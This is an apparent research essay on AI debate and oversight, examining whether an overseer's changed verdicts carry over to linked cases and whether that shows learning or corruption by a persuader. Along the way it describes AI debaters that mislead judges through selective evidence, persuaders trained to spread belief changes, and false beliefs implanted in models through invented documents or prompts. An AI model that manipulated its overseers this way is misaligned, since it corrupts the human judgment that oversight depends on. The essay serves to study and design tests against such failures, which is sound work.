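Some inconsistency does not come from random sampling, so repeating the same prompt will not reveal it. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, and read the probabilities of the two answers directly instead of sampling replies. Swapping the order of the two violations changed the models' ranking of moral values, or the pattern of contradictions in it, in 26 of 30 sets of questions.

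Averaging over different prompts can also hide inconsistency. When Wasson and colleagues averaged over all the sets and both orders, four of the five models seemed to have an orderly ranking of values, and the four rankings were nearly the same. But for three of these models, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from individual sets. The researchers had to turn reasoning off to read the probabilities, so models that reason before answering may do better. However, *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found that step-by-step reasoning did not generally make older models' preferences more consistent.

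Wording is another source of systematic inconsistency. Yagubyan rewrote the judging instructions without changing their meaning, and the majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases tested. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) reports contradictions in up to 78% of pairs of answers when small open models discussed the same moral scenario under different framings. But some framings raised slightly different moral questions, so part of that figure may be reasonable variation.

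Suppose a model overseer condemns the hall summary in all 20 runs when "unacceptable" is the first option, and approves of it in all 20 when "acceptable" comes first. Its verdict depends entirely on the order of the options, but because it condemns the summary in half the runs overall, the average could be mistaken for partial propagation. With 40 runs available, the experimenter should therefore use five wordings in both orders, with four runs of each combination, and report the results for each combination before averaging.

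Model overseers need controls too. If a model condemns the hall summary in 36 of 40 runs after the school-board discussion and in 34 of 40 after a discussion of an unrelated case, the arguments about the roof explain little of its high score.

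## How far changed judgments carry over in experiments

In the experiment closest to this test, Carro and colleagues asked some judges about a different subtopic from the one they had heard debated. The questions covered ten scientific and technical topics that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft, images of black holes and lab-grown embryo models. For each topic, the researchers wrote a true and a false general stance, and ten pairs of specific claims to match.

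On supersonic aircraft, the true stance is that humans have built aircraft that can fly at or above the speed of sound, and the false stance is that nobody has done so reliably. In one pair of specific claims, about US policy in the 1970s, the true claim is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false claim is that it supported exploratory research but changed its priorities after concluding that such flights weren't viable.

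A judge who thinks supersonic aircraft have never existed will tend to choose the second claim. If a debate convinces her that the ban held back a real market, she has to accept that the aircraft existed. She should then think differently about other questions, such as whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight that showed the aircraft to be unworkable.

Each judge first chose a general stance, then chose between two specific claims and rated her confidence from 0 to 100. She then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which had three turns each of at most 100 words. Each debater had to argue in line with one of the general stances, so a debate about the ban was also about whether supersonic aircraft exist. Afterwards, 92 judges answered the debated question again, and another 89 answered a question on a different subtopic.

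| | Debated question again | New question |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 92 | 89 |
| Right before the debate | 41.3% | 50.6% |
| Right after the debate | 57.6% | 58.4% |
| Average confidence before | 58.2 | 53.1 |
| Average confidence after | 67.9 | 57.1 |

The rise on the debated question is statistically significant, but the result on the new question isn't significantly better than chance. (The reported p-value of 1.0 makes it sound as if nothing happened, but that figure includes a correction for making many comparisons. Without it, 52 right answers out of 89 would give a p-value of about 0.14.)

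### What the intervals permit

Carro and colleagues interpret these results as a sign that the benefit of debate transfers to related subtopics. Their main reason is that the judges of the debated question ended up only 0.8 points behind the other group.

The data are consistent with this reading, but also with very different ones. Failing to find a difference between two groups of about 90 people is weak evidence that there isn't one. The 95% interval for accuracy on the new question runs from 49% to 67%, so the judges may have done no better than guessing. The interval for the difference between the groups runs from −15.0 to +13.3 points. At the upper end, judges would do 13 points worse on an undebated question than on a debated one, which would wipe out most of the 16 points that judges of the debated question gained.

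The groups also started from different levels. Judges who answered the debated question again improved by 16.3 points, and those who got a new question improved by 7.9. Measured by these gains rather than by final scores, only about half of the benefit carried over. This estimate is no more certain than the one based on final scores, because a rough 95% interval for the difference between the gains runs from −7 to +24 points.

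Even the 7.9 points don't show that the judges improved, because they answered different questions before and after the debate, and the later ones may have been easier. Comparing the final score with 50% doesn't solve this, because people who have read no debate needn't score 50%. Across the study's five experiments, the judges' accuracy before the debate or consultancy ranged from 41% to 52%. A control group could provide a baseline by reading an unrelated debate about black holes and then answering the question about the accident in 2000.

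### How much a general stance settles

The effect on new questions may be small partly because the debated claim doesn't strictly entail their answers. The debated claim nearly entails the general stance, since a ban can't hold back an existing market for supersonic flights unless supersonic aircraft exist. But the general stance only makes the next specific claim more likely, since supersonic aircraft can exist even if the accident in 2000 involved a test flight.

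On some topics this second step is even weaker. In one pair of claims, the scientist Jacob Hanna studies either embryo models made without sperm or eggs or genetic disorders in early embryos. A judge who learns that scientists are making progress on such models gains very little evidence about which of the two Hanna studies.

Carro and colleagues say that a general stance only makes the matching specific claim more likely. In the answers judges gave before the debates, the general and specific answers matched 67% of the time, compared with about half if they were unrelated. A judge's general stance therefore doesn't entail a verdict on the new questions. For example, a judge who comes to believe in supersonic aircraft but still chooses the test flight has probably made a bad guess, but she hasn't contradicted herself.

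One can estimate how much carry-over such links would call for. Before the debate, the judges in the second group who held the true general stance got 73% of the specific questions right, compared with 31% for those who held the false one. Suppose the debates moved a net 16% of judges from the false stance to the true one, the same share as moved to the right answer on the debated question. By the McGuire-Wyer equation, accuracy on new questions should then rise by

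0.16 × (0.73 − 0.31) ≈ 0.07

or 7 points, close to the 7.9 that Carro and colleagues observed. So the result is roughly what complete carry-over would look like, given links this loose. But 89 judges are far too few to distinguish 7 points from zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size, an experimenter would need about 400 judges for a comparison with 50%, or about 800 in each group for a comparison with a control group. (The estimate is rough, because people who already held the true stance may know more about the subject than new converts do.)

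### Which judges had changed their minds

The 89 judges in the second group never answered the debated question again, so nobody knows which of them changed their verdict on it. The paper counts "belief reversals" for this group, with 20.2% going from wrong to right and 12.4% from right to wrong. But each reversal compares answers to two different questions, such as one about the ban and one about the accident, so a judge can be counted without having changed her mind about anything.

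In the group that answered the debated question twice, 23 of the 92 judges changed their answer, 19 of them for the better. If the other group was similar, about three quarters of its judges had no changed verdict to carry over, and their answers dilute any effect on the rest.

In the second group, judges who began with the false stance went from 31% right on the first question to 48% on the new one, while those who began with the true stance went from 73% to 71%. One would expect this pattern if the debates mainly helped people who were wrong about the general issue. However, the difference isn't statistically reliable, and people who start low have more room to improve. Judges who began with the false stance also did no better than chance on the new questions.

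A judge can also get the new question right without using the general stance. In the debate about the ban, one debater mentions that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. A judge who remembers this has direct evidence that supersonic planes carried paying passengers, which makes a commercial flight in 2000 more plausible. If she relies on that evidence, she has carried over a fact rather than a verdict. An experimenter could tell the two apart by searching the transcripts for such facts, as they would for leaked verdicts.

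### A model that followed its assigned stance

Carro and colleagues also tried new questions on a model judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which dates from 2025. Since it already knew most of the answers, they instructed it to hold either the true or the false general stance on each topic. Its average accuracy hardly changed, from 51.8% before the debate to 51.0% on the new question. But this average conceals two shifts in opposite directions:

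| Assigned stance | Right before the debate | Right on the new question |
|---|---|---|
| True | 88.9% | 96.5% |
| False | 14.7% | 5.6% |

The share of answers that matched the assigned stance therefore rose from 87% to 95%. Each of the two shifts is significant only without a correction for multiple comparisons.

The debates seem to have made the model more consistent without changing its stance, possibly because both debaters kept connecting details to a general stance, which may have taught the model how its own stance bears on details. If human overseers react the same way, an experimenter could mistake an overseer's better grasp of an old view for a new view carrying over to other cases. It would help to report results separately for overseers who changed their verdict and those who didn't.

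The model's result is harder to interpret because its instructions were to answer from the assigned perspective, but also to revise that perspective if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. The rise in matching answers may therefore reflect better role-play.

Other models may also behave differently. On debated questions, GPT-5.2 with the false stance fell from 16.7% to 5.6% correct, but Gemini 2.5 Pro with the same instructions rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. Carro and colleagues tested neither model on undebated questions.

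### Conclusions that a message leaves out

In *Cognitive Consistency and Attitude Change* (1960), McGuire studied a stricter link, the one between the two premises of a syllogism and the conclusion they entail. Participants rated the probability of many statements, including the premises and conclusions of syllogisms. In a later session, they read messages that argued for a premise but didn't mention the conclusion.

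Belief in the unmentioned conclusions also rose, but by less than the participants' own probabilities required. This is partial propagation along a logical link. McGuire attributed the shortfall to cognitive inertia, a resistance to change in established ways of thinking, and expected the effect of a message to reach remote conclusions gradually. If he was right, an experimenter who asks about probe items only on the day after a discussion may underestimate how far the change will eventually spread. This is another reason to ask again two weeks later, with a control group to allow for the Socratic effect.

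In some situations, people may instead carry a changed judgment too far. *The Proposition-Probability Model of Argument Structure and Message Acceptance* (Areni, 2002) applies the McGuire-Wyer equation to advertising. It divides an advertisement's argument into a claim, the data that support it, and a rule that connects the two. The advertisement may leave the rule unstated. For example, one telephone company advertised that it would offer greater savings because it was an online company with lower overheads. Readers had to supply the rule that companies with lower costs charge less.

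Areni predicts that people will accept a claim too readily if it rests on a chain of such steps, because they don't multiply the probabilities. Suppose an overseer gives each of three steps a probability of 0.8, assuming the steps before it hold. The chain supports the conclusion only to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51, plus the chance she gives to the conclusion being true for some other reason. If she says 0.8, she may have carried her new belief further than it warrants. Areni expects the error to grow with the number of steps.

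The model also implies that an argument will have little effect on a claim that people can already settle from what they know. An overseer with firm views about medical summaries may therefore hardly change her verdict on one, even though she followed the discussion about the school board. These are only predictions, but an experimenter can test them by varying the length of the links and asking for P(C given not-A).

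### Attitudes that spread by resemblance

Most research on indirect persuasion has used links much looser than entailment. Lateral attitude change occurs when an attempt to change someone's attitude to one thing, the focal object, affects their attitude to related things, the lateral objects. Researchers call this generalization if attitudes to both the focal and lateral objects change, and displacement if people keep their stated attitude to the focal object and change only their attitudes to the lateral ones.

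An overseer who showed displacement would stand by her verdict on the school-board summary but start condemning similar summaries. An experimenter who gives probe items only to overseers whose verdict changed would miss this. It is worth testing the others too, both to detect displacement and to provide a comparison.

Attitudes can generalize without an argument. In *Lateral Attitude Change* (2020), Bohner, Elleringmann and colleagues showed 201 women pictures of two space aliens. One alien always appeared with pleasant pictures, such as a tropical beach, and the other with unpleasant ones, such as a bird stuck in an oil spill. The women then rated these two aliens and six others that resembled one or the other in skin colour, chin and ears.

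On a scale from −100 to +100, the alien with the pleasant pictures scored 8.3 and the other −6.4, a difference of 14.8 points. The lookalikes differed by 11.5 points, so nearly four fifths of the effect carried over to aliens that had never appeared with the pictures. The researchers had expected the effect to be strongest for the closest lookalikes, but found no sign of this. Telling half the women to disregard the pairings didn't significantly reduce the effect on their ratings.

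The link here is purely associative, since a green alien's long chin is no reason to like it. But the results look a lot like propagation, because a change in one judgment spread to several others that nobody had tried to change. An overseer may likewise condemn a second omission because it reminds her of the first, and only near-miss items can reveal this.

Resemblance doesn't always have this effect. Bohner, Linne and colleagues (2020), in a separate report also called *Lateral Attitude Change*, tried to reproduce a 1997 finding of displacement. In that study, as they describe it, Alvaro and Crano had a minority of the participants' own group argue for stricter gun control. Readers didn't accept the minority's view on guns, but they changed their attitude to letting gay men serve in the US military.

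The new experiment had 180 participants, recruited on a German university campus. Some read five arguments against an unconditional basic income, attributed either to 80% of the university's students or to 20%, and a control group read none. Everyone then gave their views on basic income and on four other topics: quotas for women in senior management, teaching disabled children in ordinary schools, a longer primary school, and online supermarkets. In pilot studies, people had judged these topics to be moderately or closely related to basic income.

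The arguments turned readers against basic income whichever group made them. Attitudes to the other four topics did not change significantly, so the researchers found no generalization, even to quotas for women, which people in the pilot studies had considered the most closely related topic. The researchers couldn't test for displacement because the minority had changed attitudes to basic income itself.

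Someone who rejects a basic income because it costs too much has no reason to change her mind about online supermarkets, so these readers were not being incoherent. In a test of overseers, these topics would be unrelated items, and verdicts on them should stay the same. We therefore learn little from the result about how people handle conclusions that do follow from what they have accepted.

### Whether careful thinking helps

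Having the overseer think harder about a changed verdict could plausibly make it spread further. Bustos, Paredes and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Extended Persuasion*. They argue that careful thinking connects an attitude more firmly to others in memory, so changing one should affect the rest more.

In their second study, 157 people memorised either a three-digit or an eleven-digit number, so that those with the longer number had less attention to spare. They then read a message for or against coffee and rated coffee and chocolate on nine-point scales. The researchers chose chocolate because people can connect it with coffee if they think about it, since both are dark, contain caffeine and give pleasure.

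People who read the message against coffee rated coffee 6.6 on average, compared with 7.7 for those who read the message in its favour. Each extra point for coffee went with an extra 0.68 points for chocolate among people with the short number, but only 0.33 among those with the long number. Bustos and colleagues conclude that careful thinking increases indirect change.

But these slopes measure how people's two ratings vary together, and the ratings may have done so before anyone read a message. People who have always liked both coffee and chocolate may report their tastes more accurately when they aren't trying to remember eleven digits. A better test is whether the message, which the researchers assigned at random, affected chocolate ratings more when people could think carefully.

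The message did affect the chocolate ratings, which differed by about 0.6 points between readers of the two messages, compared with 1.0 for coffee. This effect didn't depend significantly on which number people had to remember. The study is reasonable evidence that a message can influence attitudes to something it doesn't mention. It doesn't establish that careful thinking strengthens the influence, but this may still be true, because a difference of this kind is hard to detect with 157 people.

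Their first study gives less support. In it, 213 students listed good or bad points of the Mediterranean diet and then gave their opinion of overweight people. Attitudes toward the diet and toward overweight people were more closely connected among students who listed more points. But listing good rather than bad points had no significant effect on students' opinion of overweight people, so there was no clear indirect change that careful thinking could have strengthened.

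Bustos and colleagues treat the link between coffee and chocolate as an association, but some readers may have reasoned from one to the other. The message against coffee warned that caffeine is a drug that causes dependence, which is also a modest argument against chocolate. Its warning about stomach acid needn't apply to chocolate. The study didn't ask readers which argument had convinced them, so it can't distinguish those who applied an argument about coffee to chocolate from those who reacted to a resemblance between the two.

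Another study they describe has a similar ambiguity. In 2020, Wolstenholme and colleagues had people read about the effects of red and processed meat on health, the environment or both. The readers ate less red and processed meat, and this change predicted less willingness to eat meat and dairy products in general. That extension makes sense for someone who worries about the environmental effects of raising cattle, but the case for giving up milk is much less clear for someone who worries about processed meat and health.

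### When the principle changes instead

In the experiments so far, people could either extend a new view to other cases or fail to. They can also revise the principle behind their views, and Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) found that one awkward case can be enough to make them do so. In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, participants strongly endorsed the utilitarian principle that one should do whatever produces the best overall result. They then considered a dilemma in which the great majority of people reject the act that would produce that result.

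After judging the dilemma, participants believed less firmly in the principle, and the change lasted at least several hours. The principle and the dilemma are linked logically, unlike most of the attitudes studied in such experiments, because the principle entails a verdict on the dilemma. Most participants gave the opposite verdict, and their weaker belief in the principle corresponds to retraction. This also suggests that the first difficult probe item may weaken belief in the principle on which all the later items depend, which is another reason to vary their order.

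Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) studied how people learn which kind of moral reasoning to trust. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, more than 2,000 people faced a series of dilemmas in which following a moral rule led to one choice and weighing costs and benefits led to the other. They learned the consequences of each decision before making the next.

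Participants gradually came to prefer whichever approach had led to better outcomes. Their preference carried over to donations of real money and to moral convictions outside the experiment. Computer models of their choices suggested that many of them had learned about the approach in general rather than about particular acts.

This is some of the best evidence that moral learning can reach new cases, but the earlier results caused the later judgments without logically entailing them. A rule that led to bad results in several invented dilemmas may still be the right one for the next. A participant who stops trusting it is generalising from experience, and she could have kept to it without contradicting herself. The new judgment would follow logically if the participants had accepted a premise such as "whichever approach worked best so far is the right one to use now".

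Conversations with an AI system can also affect beliefs that were not discussed. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Their belief in other, unrelated conspiracy theories also fell.

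The falsity of one conspiracy theory doesn't entail that another is false. The participants may have drawn a reasonable lesson about the kind of evidence such theories rest on, or they may have become more sceptical of conspiracy theories in general. In a test of overseers, a change like this on unrelated items would count as general drift, though people who want to reduce belief in conspiracy theories would welcome it.

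### What it would take to complete the test

None of these experiments was a complete test. McGuire's had the strictest links, but its messages contained arguments about statements rather than about an overseer's verdicts on cases. The study by Carro and colleagues used the right kind of judges and debates, and would need only a few changes to become a complete test.

The judges would answer the debated question again after the debate, so the experimenter could see who had changed their mind. They would also answer some of the new questions before the debate. After the last question, each judge would say how likely a commercial flight in 2000 would be if supersonic aircraft existed, and how likely if they didn't. The experimenter could then calculate how far that judge's answer should have moved.

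Some of the new questions should have answers that follow from the general stance. For example, the experimenter could ask whether a textbook is right to say that no aircraft has ever flown as fast as sound. Anyone who accepts the true general stance must answer no. Near-miss questions would also be about aviation, but the general stance wouldn't settle them. One could ask which country built the first jet airliner. A control group would answer the same questions after reading a debate about black holes.

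Tighter links would also reduce the number of judges needed. Suppose judges with the true general stance get a new question right 95% of the time, and those with the false stance only 10%. If a debate moves a net 16% of judges to the true stance, accuracy should rise by about 14 points instead of 7. Detecting complete carry-over would then take a little over 200 judges in each group instead of 800.

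## What a coherent or incoherent pattern shows about the overseer

An experimenter who has checked the links, used a control group and allowed for random slips knows which of the overseer's verdicts changed, but not why. The overseer may have changed her verdict because the discussion gave her a good reason for the new one, which we can call learning. Or something else may have changed it, such as a vivid phrase, a wish to please, or a misleading argument for a false principle, which we can call corruption. A real discussion can involve both, but the pure cases are easier to compare. The results can form four main patterns, and each could come from learning or from corruption.

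### Linked items move and near misses stay

After the discussion, the overseer also condemns the hall and library summaries, answers the playground item correctly, and keeps her old verdict on the summary with the missing page. If she has learned, she understands why it is wrong to hide a decisive fact from people who must decide, and she recognises the same wrong in new settings.

She could give the same answers if she had adopted the principle without examining it. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) describes how people can let an AI system form their beliefs for them. Some of these beliefs stay isolated, but others change what else the person believes. For example, someone may adopt a chatbot's opinion about which news sources are reliable and then believe whatever those sources report. The paper has no data on how often this happens, but the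 example shows that a belief can affect many of a person's other beliefs even if they have never thought about it critically.

The experimenter can separate the two explanations by showing the overseer a case where the principle gives a bad result, such as the summary for a hiring panel that leaves out a candidate's pregnancy. An overseer who understands why leaving out a decisive fact is usually wrong will probably notice that the panel should not use this one, and narrow her principle. One who applies the principle as a formula will probably condemn the summary. A thoughtful overseer might condemn it too, so the experimenter should also ask the overseer for her reasons.

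### Only the discussed case moves

The overseer condemns only the school-board summary. She may have learned something narrow, such as the danger of damp, or given in to a persistent debater.

The overseer's stated reason is the best place to start. If she mentioned the damp, the experimenter can ask her about a summary that hides a damp problem at another school. If she condemns that summary too, she has learned a narrow lesson and is applying it. If she approves of it and can't name a relevant difference, damp probably wasn't what changed her mind.

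It also helps to have someone who took no part in the discussion ask the overseer about the school-board summary again. If her new verdict disappears once the debater is gone, she was probably giving in to pressure. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) reports a similar check on GPT-4o-mini, in which the researchers repeated the original question without the persuasive context to see whether the changed answer remained. This check is less informative for a model, because removing the transcript also removes anything the model learned from it.

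### Linked items and near misses all move

If the overseer condemns every summary, including the one with the missing page, the discussion may have left her suspicious of AI systems in general. Or she may have learned something broader than the experimenter expected, such as that a system should check whether its copy of a report is complete. In that case the missing-page summary isn't a near miss for her, because it breaks the rule she learned.

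A complete and accurate summary is a useful extra test case. It violates no sensible principle about omissions, so an overseer who condemns it is probably reacting to something other than omissions.

The experimenter also needs a control conversation. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) tests whether persuading an AI agent of something irrelevant to a later task changes how it does that task, with a neutral conversation of the same number of turns as the control. For overseers, the experimenter could add a third group that hears an AI system criticised for something other than an omission, such as writing a pupil's essay. If this group becomes just as strict about summaries, the principle about omissions explains little of the change.

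### The overseer retracts

An overseer who gives up her new principle when she reads the medical summary has restored coherence, and she may have learned something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the standard method of moral philosophy as revising principles, judgments about cases, or both until they agree. If a debater talked her into a principle that was too broad, the medical case may show her the mistake.

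She may also drop a sound principle for a bad reason. Suppose her own hospital uses the system that wrote the patient's summary, so condemning it would cause her trouble. John Rawls, who proposed the method, wanted to start from judgments that people make when they are well informed, calm, and have nothing to gain or lose. The experimenter can therefore check whether she applies her reason for retracting to the pension summary, where she has no stake. If she excuses the hospital's system for acting in the reader's interest but doesn't excuse the pension summary's author for the same reason, she is probably protecting the hospital.

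### From failed propagation to an exposure-specific change

When only the discussed case moves, it is tempting to conclude that the overseer didn't learn anything. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The discussion changed the overseer's verdict on the school-board summary.
2. If she had changed it for a general reason, she would also have changed her verdicts on the linked items.
3. She did not change her verdicts on the linked items.
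4. Therefore, she did not change her verdict on the school-board summary for a general reason.
5. A change without a general reason is confined to the case, wording or arguments she met.
6. Therefore, the change is exposure-specific.
7. An exposure-specific change is corruption.
8. Therefore, the discussion corrupted her judgment.

Lines 1 and 3 are matters of measurement, and line 5 is close to a definition. Lines 2 and 7 are much less secure.

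Line 2 is false if the overseer's general reason has an exception that she hasn't stated. She may feel that patients are different without being able to explain how. The experimenter can look for the exception by varying the medical case one detail at a time. If the overseer approves the summary whenever the omission spares a frightened person and condemns it otherwise, she has been following a rule all along.

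She may also fail to notice the link, for example if she reads the patient's summary as a question about medicine and never thinks of the roof. To check for this, the experimenter can show her the two cases side by side after her last verdict. If she immediately changes her verdict on the patient's summary, she probably already had the reason but hadn't applied it. The control group should see the same pair, because the comparison alone might change people's minds.

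Or she may simply be slow, as McGuire's idea of cognitive inertia suggests, and succeed with new items two weeks later.

Line 2 also assumes that people either have a reason or lack it, but a belief can guide some answers and not others. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents stating that gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. An overseer might likewise apply her principle when judging summaries and ignore it when giving advice.

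Line 7 fails if the overseer was right to learn something narrow. Suppose a surveyor convinces her that one particular roof is about to collapse. She then changes her verdict on that building alone, as she should. Her verdicts on the linked cases stay the same because the new verdict has no bearing on them, and the experimenter was wrong to link them.

Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, point out a dilemma for anyone who tries to discredit a moral belief by its causes. The suspect influence may not be a main basis of the belief, or it may not make the belief unjustified. If the experimenter suspects the phrase about wet classrooms, they can test whether it was a main basis by giving other overseers the same discussion without it. If just as many change their verdicts, it wasn't. If far fewer do, the experimenter still has to ask whether the phrase misled the overseers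 or made them notice a real danger to children.

If a changed verdict fails to carry over to the cases it entails, that is therefore a reason to investigate. It supports a charge of corruption only to the extent that the experimenter has ruled out these honest explanations.

### A false principle can spread coherently

Conversely, if the linked verdicts change and the near misses do not, it is reasonable to conclude that the change isn't exposure-specific, since an exposure-specific change would have left the linked verdicts the same. Concluding that the overseer has learned something is a further step, and the main objection to it is that a false principle can spread just as coherently as a true one.

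Suppose a debater persuades another overseer that a knowing omission is acceptable if and only if its author meant to benefit somebody. This overseer approves of the school-board, hall and medical summaries, and condemns the library summary, whose author only wanted a better rating. He applies his principle perfectly, and so does the overseer who condemns all four because their authors hid decisive facts. But they disagree about three of the summaries, so they can't both be right.

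Philosophers call this the alternative systems objection to the theory that coherence justifies beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* pairs it with the isolation objection, the challenge of explaining how agreement among beliefs could by itself reveal anything about the world outside them. Richard Brandt raised a similar worry that reflective equilibrium might produce a "coherent fiction". *A Phenomenal Defense of Reflective Equilibrium* (Ellis and McBrayer, 2019) discusses this worry under the name "Garbage-In, Garbage-Out".

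Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that the method requires people to consider all the relevant principles and arguments, and that views which survive this deserve some credit. That reply is fair for someone who has considered them all, but an overseer in a debate has heard only what the debaters chose to mention. Her principle may fit her verdicts because nobody mentioned the cases it doesn't fit.

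Slocum and colleagues gave a language model 24 false beliefs, one at a time, by training it on tens of thousands of invented documents. One was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then asked questions such as how much a bakery should budget for maintaining its equipment, which depends on how long ovens last at the temperatures bakers use. The trained models often reasoned from the false belief even when it was several steps removed from the question.

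They also kept most of these beliefs when another model argued against them, and sometimes tried to convert their opponent. Models that had merely read a persuasive prompt used the false belief in related questions too, but often abandoned it under challenge. Challenging an overseer can therefore reveal whether a belief is firmly held. It can't establish that the belief is true. (The method worked less well on claims that contradict basic knowledge, so overseers may also be harder to mislead about things they know well.)

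In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order in which professional philosophers read moral scenarios affected their verdicts and, substantially, which general principles they then endorsed. One of these principles was the doctrine of double effect, which people use to justify diverting a runaway trolley but not pushing a man into its path (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015). A philosopher who has come to judge the two cases alike has less reason to endorse that doctrine, so her principle and her verdicts may agree even though both depend partly on which case she happened to read first.

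Developers can train a model to be more consistent without improving its judgment. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a small model to argue about moral dilemmas, with the model itself judging which arguments were best. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict on 14.3% of ambiguous dilemmas before training and 6.6% after. But its accuracy at identifying the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and the share of cases in which it accepted the user's framing of a personal problem rose from 5.2% to 7.5%. The researchers warn that consistency checks would hide this risk. Giving the same answer in either order is easier than extending a principle to new cases, so the study isn't direct evidence about propagation, but it shows that consistency can improve while accuracy falls.

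A correct verdict on the discussed case doesn't remove the problem either. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes an imagined debater who rightly argues that a bridge is unsafe, but selects evidence that hints at neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the correct verdict about safety and may later blame the maintenance crew, although nobody has argued that the crew was at fault. In the paper's mathematical model of debate, a debater can pass on such hints with little effect on its chance of winning. The paper doesn't test whether real judges' later verdicts change, but an experimenter could by also asking them who was to blame.

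### How much propagation should change the odds

These objections don't make propagation worthless as evidence. Its value depends on how much more often it happens after learning than after corruption. By Bayes' rule,

odds of learning afterwards = odds of learning before × P(pattern given learning) / P(pattern given corruption)

Suppose the experimenter initially thinks learning and corruption equally likely. In this invented example, the changed verdict propagates with probability 0.8 if the overseer has learned. If the persuader has corrupted the overseer with vivid details, the probability is 0.4, because that kind of corruption seldom spreads to new cases. If the persuader has done so by arguing from general principles, true or false, the probability is 0.75, because that kind spreads almost as well as learning.

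| | Persuader relies on vivid details | Persuader argues from principles |
|---|---|---|
| P(propagation given learning) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| P(propagation given corruption) | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| Propagation multiplies the odds of learning by | 2 | 1.07 |
| Probability of learning after propagation | 67% | 52% |
| Failed propagation multiplies the odds by | 0.33 | 0.8 |
| Probability of learning after failed propagation | 25% | 44% |

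When an overseer's changed verdict carries over to the cases it entails, the odds that the overseer learned something double if the persuader relies on vivid details but barely change if the persuader argues from principles, even though the overseer gives exactly the same answers to both.

The calculation should also include the honest reasons for failure, because they lower the probability that an overseer who has learned something will propagate it. If that probability is only 60%, failure with the first persuader multiplies the odds that the overseer learned something by 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 0.67. The probability of learning then falls from 50% to 40%, not to 25%.

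More probe items help to establish that propagation happened, but they add little evidence about why. If ten verdicts each doubled the odds and were independent, together they would multiply the odds by 1,024. But they all come from one overseer applying one principle, and once she has accepted it, her tenth verdict is almost predictable from the other nine.

The philosopher C. I. Lewis argued that if several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, it is probably true, because they would be unlikely to invent the same falsehood. But he held that each witness must have some credibility to begin with. Erik Olsson later proved that independent reports that are worthless individually remain worthless together, because each multiplies the odds that the story is true by 1.

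Nearly worthless reports are still weak evidence when combined. If ten overseers each heard a different persuader argue from principles, each report would multiply the odds by 1.07, and all ten together would multiply them by about 1.9. That is less than a single overseer's report does in the other column. If all ten had heard the same argument from the same system, their combined effect would be even smaller.

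The figure of 0.75 becomes more realistic if developers reward persuaders for changes that spread. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, met a similar problem when they trained a model to treat any statement in a marked part of its prompt as true. After training with 10,000 invented facts, the model acted as if it believed new false statements on 86% of simple questions, up from 9%. They then rewarded it for acting on the facts without mentioning the prompt. Its scores rose further on some tests, but they point out that these scores had become harder to trust because they had trained the model on their main measure of belief.

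They therefore also checked the model's internal activity, which the training hadn't rewarded directly, for signs that the model represented the facts as false, and found few. An experimenter who tests overseers also needs a separate measure, and should keep the probe items out of the persuader's training.

### Adding items with known answers

To distinguish a true belief that has spread from a false one, the experimenter needs probe items whose correct answers don't depend on the overseer or the persuader. Such items exist for factual claims. Suppose a debate persuades the overseer that a summarization system deliberately leaves out facts that would cause delay. The experimenter has ten of the system's other summaries and the original documents, and asks the overseer which summaries are missing such a fact. If the claim is false, she can extend it coherently to all ten and be wrong about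 most of them.

Suppose that, among overseers whose new belief has spread, 70% of those who have learned get at least eight of the ten right, compared with only 20% of those whom the discussion has corrupted. A score of eight or more then multiplies the odds of learning by 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5. Even with the persuader who argues from principles, the odds rise to 1.07 × 3.5 ≈ 3.7, a probability of about 79%. The pairs of true and false claims that Carro and colleagues wrote could serve the same purpose.

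Checking an overseer's verdicts against known answers won't reveal every kind of corruption. An overseer may accept a true claim because she likes the debater, and she will then score as well as someone who understood the evidence. To test for this, the experimenter can have the same debater argue for a false claim. If she accepts that too and applies it just as readily to the cases it entails, her high score on the true claim depended more on which claim the debater argued for than on her judgment.

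Moral principles have no answer key, so the nearest substitute is the considered verdicts of people who are well informed, have no stake in the cases and never heard the persuader. If they agree with the overseer, the persuader can't have produced that agreement, but it isn't proof because they may share her prejudices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar requirement for reflective equilibrium, that a background theory should draw on judgments other than those that already support the principle. By the same reasoning, the overseer's verdict on the school-board summary can't count as independent support for the principle used to persuade her to give it.

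The experimenter can also replace the invented 0.4 and 0.75 with measurements. Some overseers would hear debaters argue for claims that the experimenter knows to be false, and the experimenter would tell them the truth when the study ends. Among the overseers who accept a false claim, the share who extend it to new cases estimates how often corruption of this kind spreads. If that share is close to the share for true claims, then with those debaters, propagation is almost no evidence of learning.
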